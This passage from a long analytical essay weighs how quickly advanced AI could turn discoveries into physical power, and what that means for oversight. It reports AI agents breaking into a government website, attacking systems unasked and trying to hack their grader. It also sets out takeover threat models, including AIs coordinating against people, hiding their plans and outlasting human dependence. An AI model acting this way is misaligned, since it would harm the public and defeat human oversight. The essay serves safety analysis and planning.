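The main discovery came from a side investigation. An agent reading the DNA next to an odd enzyme noticed a sequence that repeated at even intervals, as in CRISPR. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs miss such oddities because they look only for features someone specified beforehand. A human expert can notice them but can't read billions of sequences.

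Other scientists questioned how new the discovery was. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). A blog post, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), adds that the team had studied the enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but hadn't published anything.

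Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't see them. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic's descriptions of the human role vary. The announcement says the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction", but the technical report describes a second phase in which the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Amodei wrote that Claude had "mostly, though not entirely" found the system.

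Even if Mestre's team made the discovery first, the agents searched an enormous database in less than a day, so the dispute does little to weaken the evidence about speed. It matters more for originality, because if the model had somehow learned of the team's work, the search would be weaker evidence that an AI can notice something unexpected.

As of early October, Anthropic didn't know what the enzyme system does. Its scientists found that the repeats produce a set of short RNA molecules, but they hadn't shown that the enzyme is active. People did all of this laboratory work. An AI can suggest what an unfamiliar enzyme might do, but testing the suggestion usually requires making the enzyme or growing cells that contain it.

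### What is still slow?

AI can quickly analyse the results of a finished experiment. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw measurements of a routine chemical sample. The model returned two sets of results, in 19 and 23 minutes. Its figure for the sample's purity was 96.4 per cent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33 per cent.

The laboratory's finished report came four days after the first measurement. A chemist typically needs only half an hour to an hour for this analysis, so the sample must have spent most of those four days waiting in a queue. An always-available AI would save far more time by removing this wait than by doing the analysis faster.

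Automated laboratories can also reduce the waiting between experiments. In *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, Singh, Lane and colleagues (2025) connected AI models to a robotic laboratory at the University of Illinois. The models proposed changes to an enzyme, robots made and tested the new versions, and the results guided the next proposals.

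In four rounds over four weeks, the system made an enzyme that helps farm animals get phosphorus from their feed 26 times more active in neutral conditions. It also made a second enzyme 16 times more active in a chosen reaction. It needed fewer than 500 versions of each enzyme.

Each round took about a week on average, which is too long for a five-day project. A smarter AI might need fewer rounds, but it couldn't shorten a round without speeding up the physical steps. People also had to build the laboratory beforehand and find a measurement that robots could make.

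The examples fall into two groups:

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| **Search, design and analysis** | |
| Analysing a chemical sample (2026) | 23 minutes |
| Searching 1.9 billion groups of proteins (2026) | 21.5 hours |
| Designing binders for more than a dozen targets (2026) | 48 hours |
| Designing a Covid-19 vaccine (2020) | 2 days |
| **Growth, testing and manufacture** | |
| One round of automated enzyme engineering (2025) | about a week |
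| Laboratory tests of new binders (2026) | weeks |
| From vaccine design to first volunteer (2020) | 9 weeks |
| From start of main vaccine trial to first result (2020) | 16 weeks |
| Making and delivering vaccines worldwide (2021) | more than a year |

The delays in the second group are compatible with Amodei's forecast for biology because many projects can run at the same time. But a single project in which each result determines the next experiment would still take weeks or months.

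New drugs take years to develop, partly because a protein that binds well is only a starting point for a drug. US regulators had not fully approved any drug discovered by AI as of August 2026, according to a company blog (Enterprise DNA, 2026). That is weak evidence against today's AI, since a drug it designed this year would still be in early tests. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a lung disease, and had a candidate by 2021 after about 18 months. Results from a mid-stage trial with 71 patients did not appear until 2025.

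### Official assessments of misuse

AI that helps researchers could also help people who want to do harm. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts, concluded that AI systems can provide information relevant to biological weapons. It also said that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that their systems would meaningfully help novices. It described the effect on real risk as much less certain, because practical obstacles remain and there is little direct evidence.

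AI companies have added protections to some models because they couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities, even though they hadn't confirmed them. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it hadn't yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

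Models have improved a great deal since then. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of an OpenAI model from June 2026 with its biological safety filters turned off. On three of four knowledge tests, a version close to the released one scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. In August, Anthropic was blocking the publicly available Claude Fable 5 from helping with protein design and other biological research that could be misused.

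*Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 novices, run to measure how much AI helps people at a laboratory bench, which knowledge tests can't show. Four of the 77 people with access to AI completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. Combining the results for individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The results are consistent with both no help and a lot of help, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

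These assessments mostly concern whether an AI could help a person do what experts already know how to do. An AI could make harm more likely by spreading those skills to more people, even if it didn't speed up the work. The strong claim requires an AI to create something new within days, which is harder because nobody yet knows what will work. A model could explain every established laboratory method perfectly and still have to wait for the results of a new experiment. But a trial in which AI barely helped novices wouldn't show that a superintelligence with skilled helpers would be slow.

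## Does the danger depend on days rather than years?

An AI that had to wait weeks for each round of laboratory results couldn't meet the strong claim's timetable of days, but it could still be dangerous. Several writers argue that AI could overpower humanity without molecular machinery or any other unknown technology, and some of them expect this to take years.

### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He leaves aside why AIs might attack people and asks only whether they would win. He assumes a great many AIs, each no cleverer than a person and able to do what a person could do while working remotely from a computer.

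The numbers are large because training an AI takes far more computing than running it. If training takes C calculations and one copy needs c calculations a second, the same amount of computing could run

N = C / (c × 31.5 million)

copies for a year. For example, with 10^30 calculations for training and 10^14 a second for each copy, N is about 320 million. Karnofsky puts it at several hundred million, using estimates from a report by Cotra. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

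Amodei expects fewer copies, but their greater speed would make up much of the difference. The argument depends more on Karnofsky's explicit assumption that the AIs coordinate with each other against people. He also uses it to answer those who expect a balance of power, in which so many companies and governments have AI that none can overpower the rest. The number of owners matters little if the AIs all take the same side.

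Kraus isn't convinced that AIs would act together against people. By the time a superintelligence appears, he writes, there could be billions of highly competent AI agents, and some might resist any single agent that tried to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, so the agents might cooperate with each other and exclude people. Kraus thinks controlling AIs' goals may be easier than that, and that the control wouldn't have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. If only a tenth of the AIs joined an attack and the rest helped to stop it, the defenders would outnumber the attackers.

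Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could act on them in time. He points out that in civil wars and revolutions, people go from not fighting to fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to win together. An attack by AIs could likewise follow years of peaceful growth. People would be buying and installing the AIs, so they would have plenty of time to notice them, but they might have very little warning of what the AIs intended.

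The AIs might not have to build much themselves, either. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, warn policymakers that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. If people build the robots for their own reasons, an AI that can wait doesn't need to build them in a week.

### A fast mind in an ordinary world

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects much less notice. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that today's language models will never become superintelligent and that someone will discover a different kind of AI that learns more like a brain. He guesses that about one consumer graphics card's worth of computing would be enough to train it to human level. Once it did anything impressive, he expects that another 0 to 30 person-years of research would make it superintelligent. That might take two years, or it might happen within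 the same week. The superintelligence would therefore appear in a world much like the present one.

These are speeds for improving software. A superintelligence that emerged within a week would still have only the existing robots and chip plants to work with. Byrnes expects it to gain power by exploiting what he calls "free energy", a term he takes from Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It means opportunities nobody has used yet, such as a profitable business nobody has started or computers nobody has secured. The amount depends on who is looking, since a better trader might still make a fortune in a market where human traders can find no more profit.

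Christiano suggested that trustworthy AIs could use up many of these opportunities before a dangerous AI appeared. Byrnes replied that this would require very gradual progress. If AI went from mediocre to superintelligent in three or even five steps, at least one step would be large, and the resulting AI would find many opportunities that earlier AIs had missed. It could then have a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all others combined.

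A large gap divided into a few steps must include at least one big step, but that step isn't necessarily big enough for an AI to defeat everybody. If the whole gap were a thousandfold on some measure of ability, five equal steps would be about fourfold each, and twenty would be about 1.4-fold each. Nobody knows how large an advantage an AI would need over the rest of the world, which would also have the factories and the armies.

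Byrnes's forecast for language models looks less likely to be right than it did in 2025. AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Neither development meets Byrnes's test, which is whether AIs can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. But both make it less plausible that present methods have a permanent limit. If those methods do lead to superintelligence, people will probably get more warning than he expects, because companies sell many of the intermediate versions.

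### A robot build-out that takes years

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, combines fast progress in software with a much slower expansion of industry. In the worse of its two endings, AI becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027. It then spends more than two years directing the construction of robots and factories, at first in special economic zones that governments set up for it. It kills humanity in mid-2030, when it no longer needs people.

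For most of that time, everyone can see the factories going up. People let it happen because the AI seems helpful and they are afraid of falling behind a rival country. The scenario is a story, so it can't show that people would behave this way, but it describes a route to extinction that doesn't require an AI to build infrastructure or weapons in days.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and forecast that such AI would arrive "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The later date delays the build-out but doesn't change how long it would take.

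### Who would keep the power on?

The AI in the scenario waits because people supply the electricity, cooling and spare parts its computers need. Yudkowsky accepts this constraint. In an online discussion of his molecular machines, he wrote that a superintelligence would need its own manufacturing before it made sense to kill the people who keep its computers turned on. He therefore rejected a suggestion to replace the machines in his argument with a more familiar way of killing people.

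The speed of construction matters even if the attack itself would be easy, because until the AI has replaced the people it depends on, it has a reason to keep them alive, and they have some chance of switching it off. That period might be very short if the AI had machines that copy themselves in hours, but it would probably last years with ordinary robots and factories.

This period ends when AIs become what Cotra calls *self-sufficient* in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), meaning that they could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips from it and build the robots that do all this. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would be killing themselves too. But she thinks AIs could plausibly take control of the world earlier and keep it while people still did important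 physical work. For that, they might need only enough power to make people go on working.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he thinks it might never happen.

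Lee's main evidence is that machines spread slowly even after they work. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose small robots delivered lunches along the pavements of a university campus. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still uncommon. He also worries about repairs, because a humanoid robot that needs a new elbow motor after a week is a poor replacement for a person who can work for 30 years. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots.

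Some of the necessary knowledge may not be written down anywhere. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AIs on that knowledge before then, because chip plants can't keep up with demand. Cotra adds that a sufficiently capable AI might work out what was missing by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

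Cotra and Lee also discuss how many people an AI would need if robots did most of the work and the AI told people what to do through earpieces. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, since a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile who can do the 1 per cent of the job that the robots can't. The number matters for a takeover because an AI might bribe or threaten a few thousand people, but it would need something like a government to keep tens of millions at work all over the world.

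Byrnes takes the dependence much less seriously. He believes AIs could wipe out humanity and rebuild an economy afterwards with very little preparation, especially if there were already enough chips in the world to run hundreds of millions of them. In a later discussion he imagined one human-level AI left alone on Earth with a chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels and build more robots out of scrap. A critic had objected that the electricity grid would fail within days, but accepted that off-grid panels would solve this problem, though slowly and painfully.

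The AI in this example has no enemies, so it does not need to hurry. Going from two robots to a million takes about 19 doublings, and it would hardly matter if each took a year. The first doubling is the difficult one, because no robot available today could build another out of scrap. Yudkowsky wrote that a moderately intelligent AI could not rebuild a collapsed economy with existing robots, but that he expected a superintelligence could. If he is right about the superintelligence, it needs molecular machinery less than his argument suggests.

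### What would it take to kill everyone?

In 2025, RAND published a study of whether an AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and extreme climate change.

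They concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, though not impossible. They found no plausible way for it to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and too spread out, but they couldn't rule out the other two. In every case the AI would need to:

- have extinction as its objective;
- control the physical systems that create the threat;
- persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed;
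- keep running without people to maintain it.

The last two conditions involve time. A long project gives people more chances to discover it, and Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But a quick attack would still leave isolated survivors for the AI to find after society had started to collapse. By then, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to a passage of the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. An AI that attacked before it was self-sufficient would probably lose its power supply before it could kill everyone.

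In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on such dangers, objects that the study uses the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. Conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 people in the country. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

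This is a fair criticism of treating the study as reassurance about takeover, which it didn't examine. But the Dutch example is weaker than it looks, because Germany already had an army in the country and ran the occupation with large numbers of soldiers, officials and local police. An AI would need robots or human collaborators to do the same. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries were still fighting, so an AI that wanted permanent control would have to defeat or deter everyone who might resist.

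Kraus argues that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that an AI would win such a conflict, because intelligence isn't the same as power. Their story about Sable depends on a world that hardly reacts. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers each time, and a plague goes on for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online supplement that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says it would take another book to assess that claim.

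A slow takeover needs more of this inattention than a fast one, because people have to keep making the same mistake for years. But people can see a warning and still disagree about what it means. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that researchers have already found signs of deception and self-preservation in advanced models. It also finds no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control. Even with three years of warning, governments could spend much of that time debating whether the evidence shows a real danger.

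### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A government could also use a fast-growing industrial base against its rivals, even if its AI did exactly as it was told. Binder notes that war planners paid for early input-output tables to learn how quickly industry could switch to making arms. An automated economy would need no workers to make weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them, so a small country could have more firepower than a much more populous one. He writes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

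In general, a lead of L years gives the leader

2^(L/T)

times the output of a rival that follows the same path, where T is the doubling time in years. With a doubling time of six months, a two-year lead would mean 16 times the production. But Binder also expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time, and at that pace the same lead is worth only 1.4 times as much electricity. Production of robots and weapons could grow faster than that, since it would start from much less. Even so, a fourfold advantage in industry as a whole would probably come several years into the build-out.

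A country that produces four times as much as one rival may still produce less than all other countries combined. If a country makes a quarter of the world's goods and doubles its output twice before anyone else begins to grow, its share rises to 57 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, it would need more than eight doublings before the others started growing.

Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in 2025 that advanced AI might allow one country to outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anybody. His argument depends on whether growth keeps speeding up. If every country eventually doubles its output once a year, the leader's output stays four times that of a rival two years behind. If doubling times keep shrinking, the gap widens even though the rival is following the same path. The leader's output could be 16 times the rival's by the time it doubled every six months, and the gap would keep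 growing after that. Limits on land, energy and materials would eventually stop this, unless the leader had already claimed most of what was left.

Rivals could shorten the lead by copying the leader's technology. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years, partly because Soviet spies obtained some of its designs. Industrial robots would be harder to keep secret than a bomb because thousands of firms would make and use them. Binder also thinks an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If both economies doubled every year, cutting a two-year lead to one year would reduce the leader's advantage from fourfold to twofold.

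Nuclear weapons make production a poor measure of who would win. Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 warheads, and a country with a quarter of its enemy's industry can still destroy the enemy's cities. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would have to be able to find or intercept nearly all of its rivals' warheads, and extra factories don't guarantee that. A very large industrial lead combined with new technology might eventually make it possible. Rivals that saw this coming would have a strong reason to sabotage the build-out or threaten war while their weapons still worked. Power stations and chip plants would be easy for saboteurs to find because they are large and can't move.

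A build-out that took years and surprised no one could also be dangerous inside a country. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder argues that this has made rulers more accountable. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position.

### Days, months and years

Planned Obsolescence sets out three milestones for AIs producing their own chips, power and machines. Cotra defines *adequacy* as the point when production could continue, if only barely, without any people, *parity* as when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people, and *supremacy* as when it would go faster without people. By supremacy, she writes, every country would rely on a fully automated military and AIs could easily take over if they tried. AI research could reach adequacy years before production does, so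 an AI might be a brilliant researcher but still need people to run its power stations.

The table applies to a hostile AI, and the parts about industry and arms also apply to a government using AI. The months and years are measured from the arrival of AI that can do most human work.

| Time | What the actor could achieve | What warning others would have | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
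| Days | Gain money, computers and human helpers; build a new industrial base only if the strong claim is right | Very little, so people would have to rely on precautions already in place | For money and computers: far greater skill than the defenders. For an industrial base: designs that work almost at once, a first set of machines that existing equipment can make in a day or two, and copying within hours |
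| Months | Re-equip some factories and expand robot production; perhaps control people who still do the physical work | Large orders, new construction and rising power use, though the purpose might be unclear | Very many capable AIs that act together, cooperative or coerced workers, and suppliers that keep delivering |
| Years | Run an industrial base without people, or produce several times as many weapons as a rival | Plenty, but people might disagree about what it meant or be unwilling to stop | Robots that can do nearly all physical work, and a build-out that people permit and rivals fail to copy or sabotage |

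## What does the argument change about planning?

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for people to respond. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, someone has to decide what to do, and then people have to do it. If these steps take n, d and a days, the response can succeed only if

n + d + a < W

where W is the number of days between the first visible sign and the moment when nobody can stop the project any more. If the strong claim is right, W could be less than a week. If only the moderate claim is right, it could be years. Nobody can measure W in advance, but there are records of how long institutions take to do their part.

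### How quickly do institutions respond?

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent was an internal one without the safeguards that public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government later gave to parliament:

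| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website is vulnerable | 88 |
| 19 September | News reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

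OpenAI told the Australian government nothing for the first 83 days. It found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, then took another 29 days to send an email. The prime minister said this was "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, 2026). The government's own nine-day delay included a weekend and almost 36 hours when the email sat in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

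Nobody treated the breach as an emergency. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records, and governments usually move faster when people are in obvious danger. But a hostile AI would try to make its first steps look unimportant, so the speed of a routine response may be the relevant one for planning.

People can also set a deadline before a crisis. In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took 342 days, and the first volunteer didn't receive a dose until day 65. The target is therefore realistic only if researchers do much of the work beforehand, for example by developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses.

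Some delays come from rules. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the American regulator held its main meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest that one reason may have been a requirement to give 15 days' public notice.

New laws take much longer. The SAFE AI Act, a draft American bill, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet safety standards. Congress hasn't passed it, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The government's power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost at once. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this as a power to stop models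 that pose "a serious and immediate danger". But officials could use it only if someone told them about the danger, and it would come too late for a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

If an AI's industrial base doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(R/T) during a response that takes R days. For the delays above, that gives:

| Response | If output doubles every year | Every month | Every week |
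|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days (notice of a regulator's meeting) | 1.03 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 92 days (the Medicare breach) | 1.2 times | 8 times | 9,000 times |
| 100 days (the vaccine target) | 1.2 times | 10 times | 20,000 times |
| 18 months (most of the SAFE AI Act) | 2.8 times | 260,000 times | More than the Earth has room for |

If doubling took a year, even slow legislation could take effect before the situation had changed radically, but if it took a week, these responses would help only if people had started them beforehand.

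### The first critical try

Engineers usually make dangerous technology safer by learning from failures. When an aeroplane crashes, investigators find out why and the manufacturer changes the design. Amodei wants a regulator for advanced AI modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose rules draw heavily on lessons from past accidents.

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argues that this method fails at what he calls the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI powerful enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He thinks people could solve the problem with unlimited retries, because they would eventually find out which ideas worked, but they can't learn from a mistake that kills them.

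Suppose a company's precautions have a 95 per cent chance of working each time it runs a dangerous new system. If failures are survivable, about one system in 20 goes wrong and people fix the cause. If any failure is final, the precautions have to work every time. The chance of that is 60 per cent over ten systems and 8 per cent over fifty, assuming the risks are independent and nobody improves the precautions. So every later system that could defeat humanity is also a critical try, unless the earlier ones help to make it safe.

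An AI could leave people without a second chance even if it builds slowly. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI takes more than two years to build its factories, and people still can't recover once it attacks. But a slow project gives them time to recover from a failed precaution. If a hostile AI escapes in March and needs human-run power stations until the following year, people might still find it and shut it down. If it can build everything it needs in a week, they would have almost no time to stop it before it could defeat them.

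The strongest reply to Yudkowsky is that weaker systems provide practice. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how training goes wrong. It describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with similar goals and greater abilities could take over much of the internet.

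Incidents like this show that some dangerous behaviour appears while it is still survivable. It's less clear that fixing the behaviour in weak systems would fix it in strong ones, since an AI may behave well only because it has no chance of winning, and no safe test can reproduce a situation in which it does. If the strong claim is right, companies need a large margin of safety before they run such a system, and they have to be willing not to run it.

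### What can wait for AI help?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's advice is mostly for a world where the moderate claim is right. They imagine the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

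It may be more realistic to assume that technology speeds up while people don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

One answer is to let AI do more of the deciding. Advisers much cleverer than people might solve many of the problems that rapid change creates, so preparing for all of those problems now could be a waste of effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some can wait, but give several reasons for acting early:

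- A problem may arrive before any AI that people can trust to help with it.
- The chance to act may close early, because someone sets a precedent or because a measure takes years to work.
- An early decision may affect the AI help itself, including how soon it comes and who can use it.

They also appeal to the *veil of ignorance*, the idea that people choose fairer rules when they don't know how they will benefit. Governments might more readily agree to share power before they know which of them will have it. A country whose industry was already years ahead would have much less reason to share.

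Their suggestions include spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. They would start building AI tools for forecasting and negotiation now, so that people are used to them before a crisis. They would also begin work on unfamiliar legal questions, such as the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space. They reason that a technical problem can wait if it will do no harm before trustworthy AI is available and people will still have the same options then.

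Some of this is too general to be very useful. Most people want responsible leaders to control powerful AI, but they disagree about who is responsible. The delayed vaccine meeting suggests a narrower task. Officials could immediately start looking for every fixed waiting period in emergency procedures and deciding when they could safely shorten it.

Relying on AI advice is also a much weaker plan if the strong claim is right. The best adviser available might be the system causing the danger, and people would have only days to find out whether its advice was honest.

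### Proposals to buy time

People could also slow the development of AI itself. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Having these tools ready would be useful even to people who disagree about when to use them.

Amodei took up the idea in September. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use it well.

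*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic is starting with a 14-day wait. Amodei has said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

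Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the effect of waiting periods using a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They found that a 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse.

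Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If researchers have to wait 60 days to use a new model, they can still use the old one to do work that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so they lose only 20 days. Over six generations, they lose 120 days. For the total delay to reach a year in this example, each wait would have to last about six months.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer to wait 14 days per generation hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations would be enough to reach dangerous abilities. Six waits would add only 84 days, even if each one stopped all research.

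The Medicare breach also suggests that a waiting period could end before anyone notices trouble. OpenAI had recorded what its agent did only by the 54th day, when a 60-day wait starting on the day of the breach would have been nearly over. A 14-day wait would have ended almost six weeks before that. Staff examining one new model closely would probably notice trouble sooner than reviewers did when they went back through billions of runs. But the usefulness of a wait depends on what staff do during it, and on whether they have the authority to extend it if they find something.

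Waiting to use a model for research also doesn't contain it. If the model is capable enough to escape and build what it needs in days, it could start on the first day of the wait, so testing and security have to begin before the model is finished.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States isn't far enough ahead of China to slow down alone for that long, so Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international one. Amodei considers such a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and AI's benefits are so large. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn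 out well if everyone does their job.

Both sides need a way to check what companies and countries are doing. Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators the kind of access to AI companies that employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. The SAFE AI Act would go further than a fixed wait by letting regulators require companies to limit how quickly their models become more capable. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let regulators ban fully automated AI research.

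Under the strong claim, a four-month delay is useful only if it lets someone finish a protection that would otherwise come too late. Four months could be enough to improve security at one data centre, but wouldn't be enough to bring most of the SAFE AI Act into force.

### Safeguards at physical steps

Rules for AI companies don't help much against a stolen or unregulated model. Checks on physical steps can still work, because a design has to be built before it can do physical harm.

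Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders and customers before shipping. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have done this voluntarily since 2009. A law requiring every supplier to do so would protect people better than voluntary checks by some, and it would stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones. Laboratories that run experiments for remote customers could have similar duties.

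Screening makes an AI's speed less of a problem because suppliers check every order before delivering it. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for the supplier's approval. Governments also don't have to discover an attack first, since the check applies to everyone. But screening covers only one kind of physical step, and someone has to keep it up to date and investigate suspicious orders quickly.

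Factories are too varied for a single check of this kind, but large ones are hard to hide. Governments could watch for unusual growth in electricity use, machine tools, chip plants and robot production. Many already publish monthly figures for industrial output. An industry that doubled its output every six months would grow by 12 per cent between reports, which people would soon notice.

More detailed figures would arrive too late. The American input-output tables rely on surveys taken every five years, and an economy that doubled annually would grow 32-fold between surveys. Collecting monthly figures on robots and chip-making equipment would be cheap compared with those surveys.

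Growth figures can show that someone is building without showing why. In a build-out like the one in *AI 2027*, governments would be proud of the numbers. Monitoring is more likely to lead to action if governments agree beforehand on what a given level of growth will trigger, such as inspections of factories that can run without people. They could negotiate the same thresholds with rivals, who will want to know that the rules apply to both sides. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could be a start.

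Monthly statistics would be too infrequent to track something that doubles every week, since it would grow about 20-fold between reports. They would also miss a first set of molecular machines in an ordinary laboratory. But only a few laboratories have suitable equipment, so a government that took this possibility seriously could keep in touch with them at very little cost.

### Will institutions set the pace?

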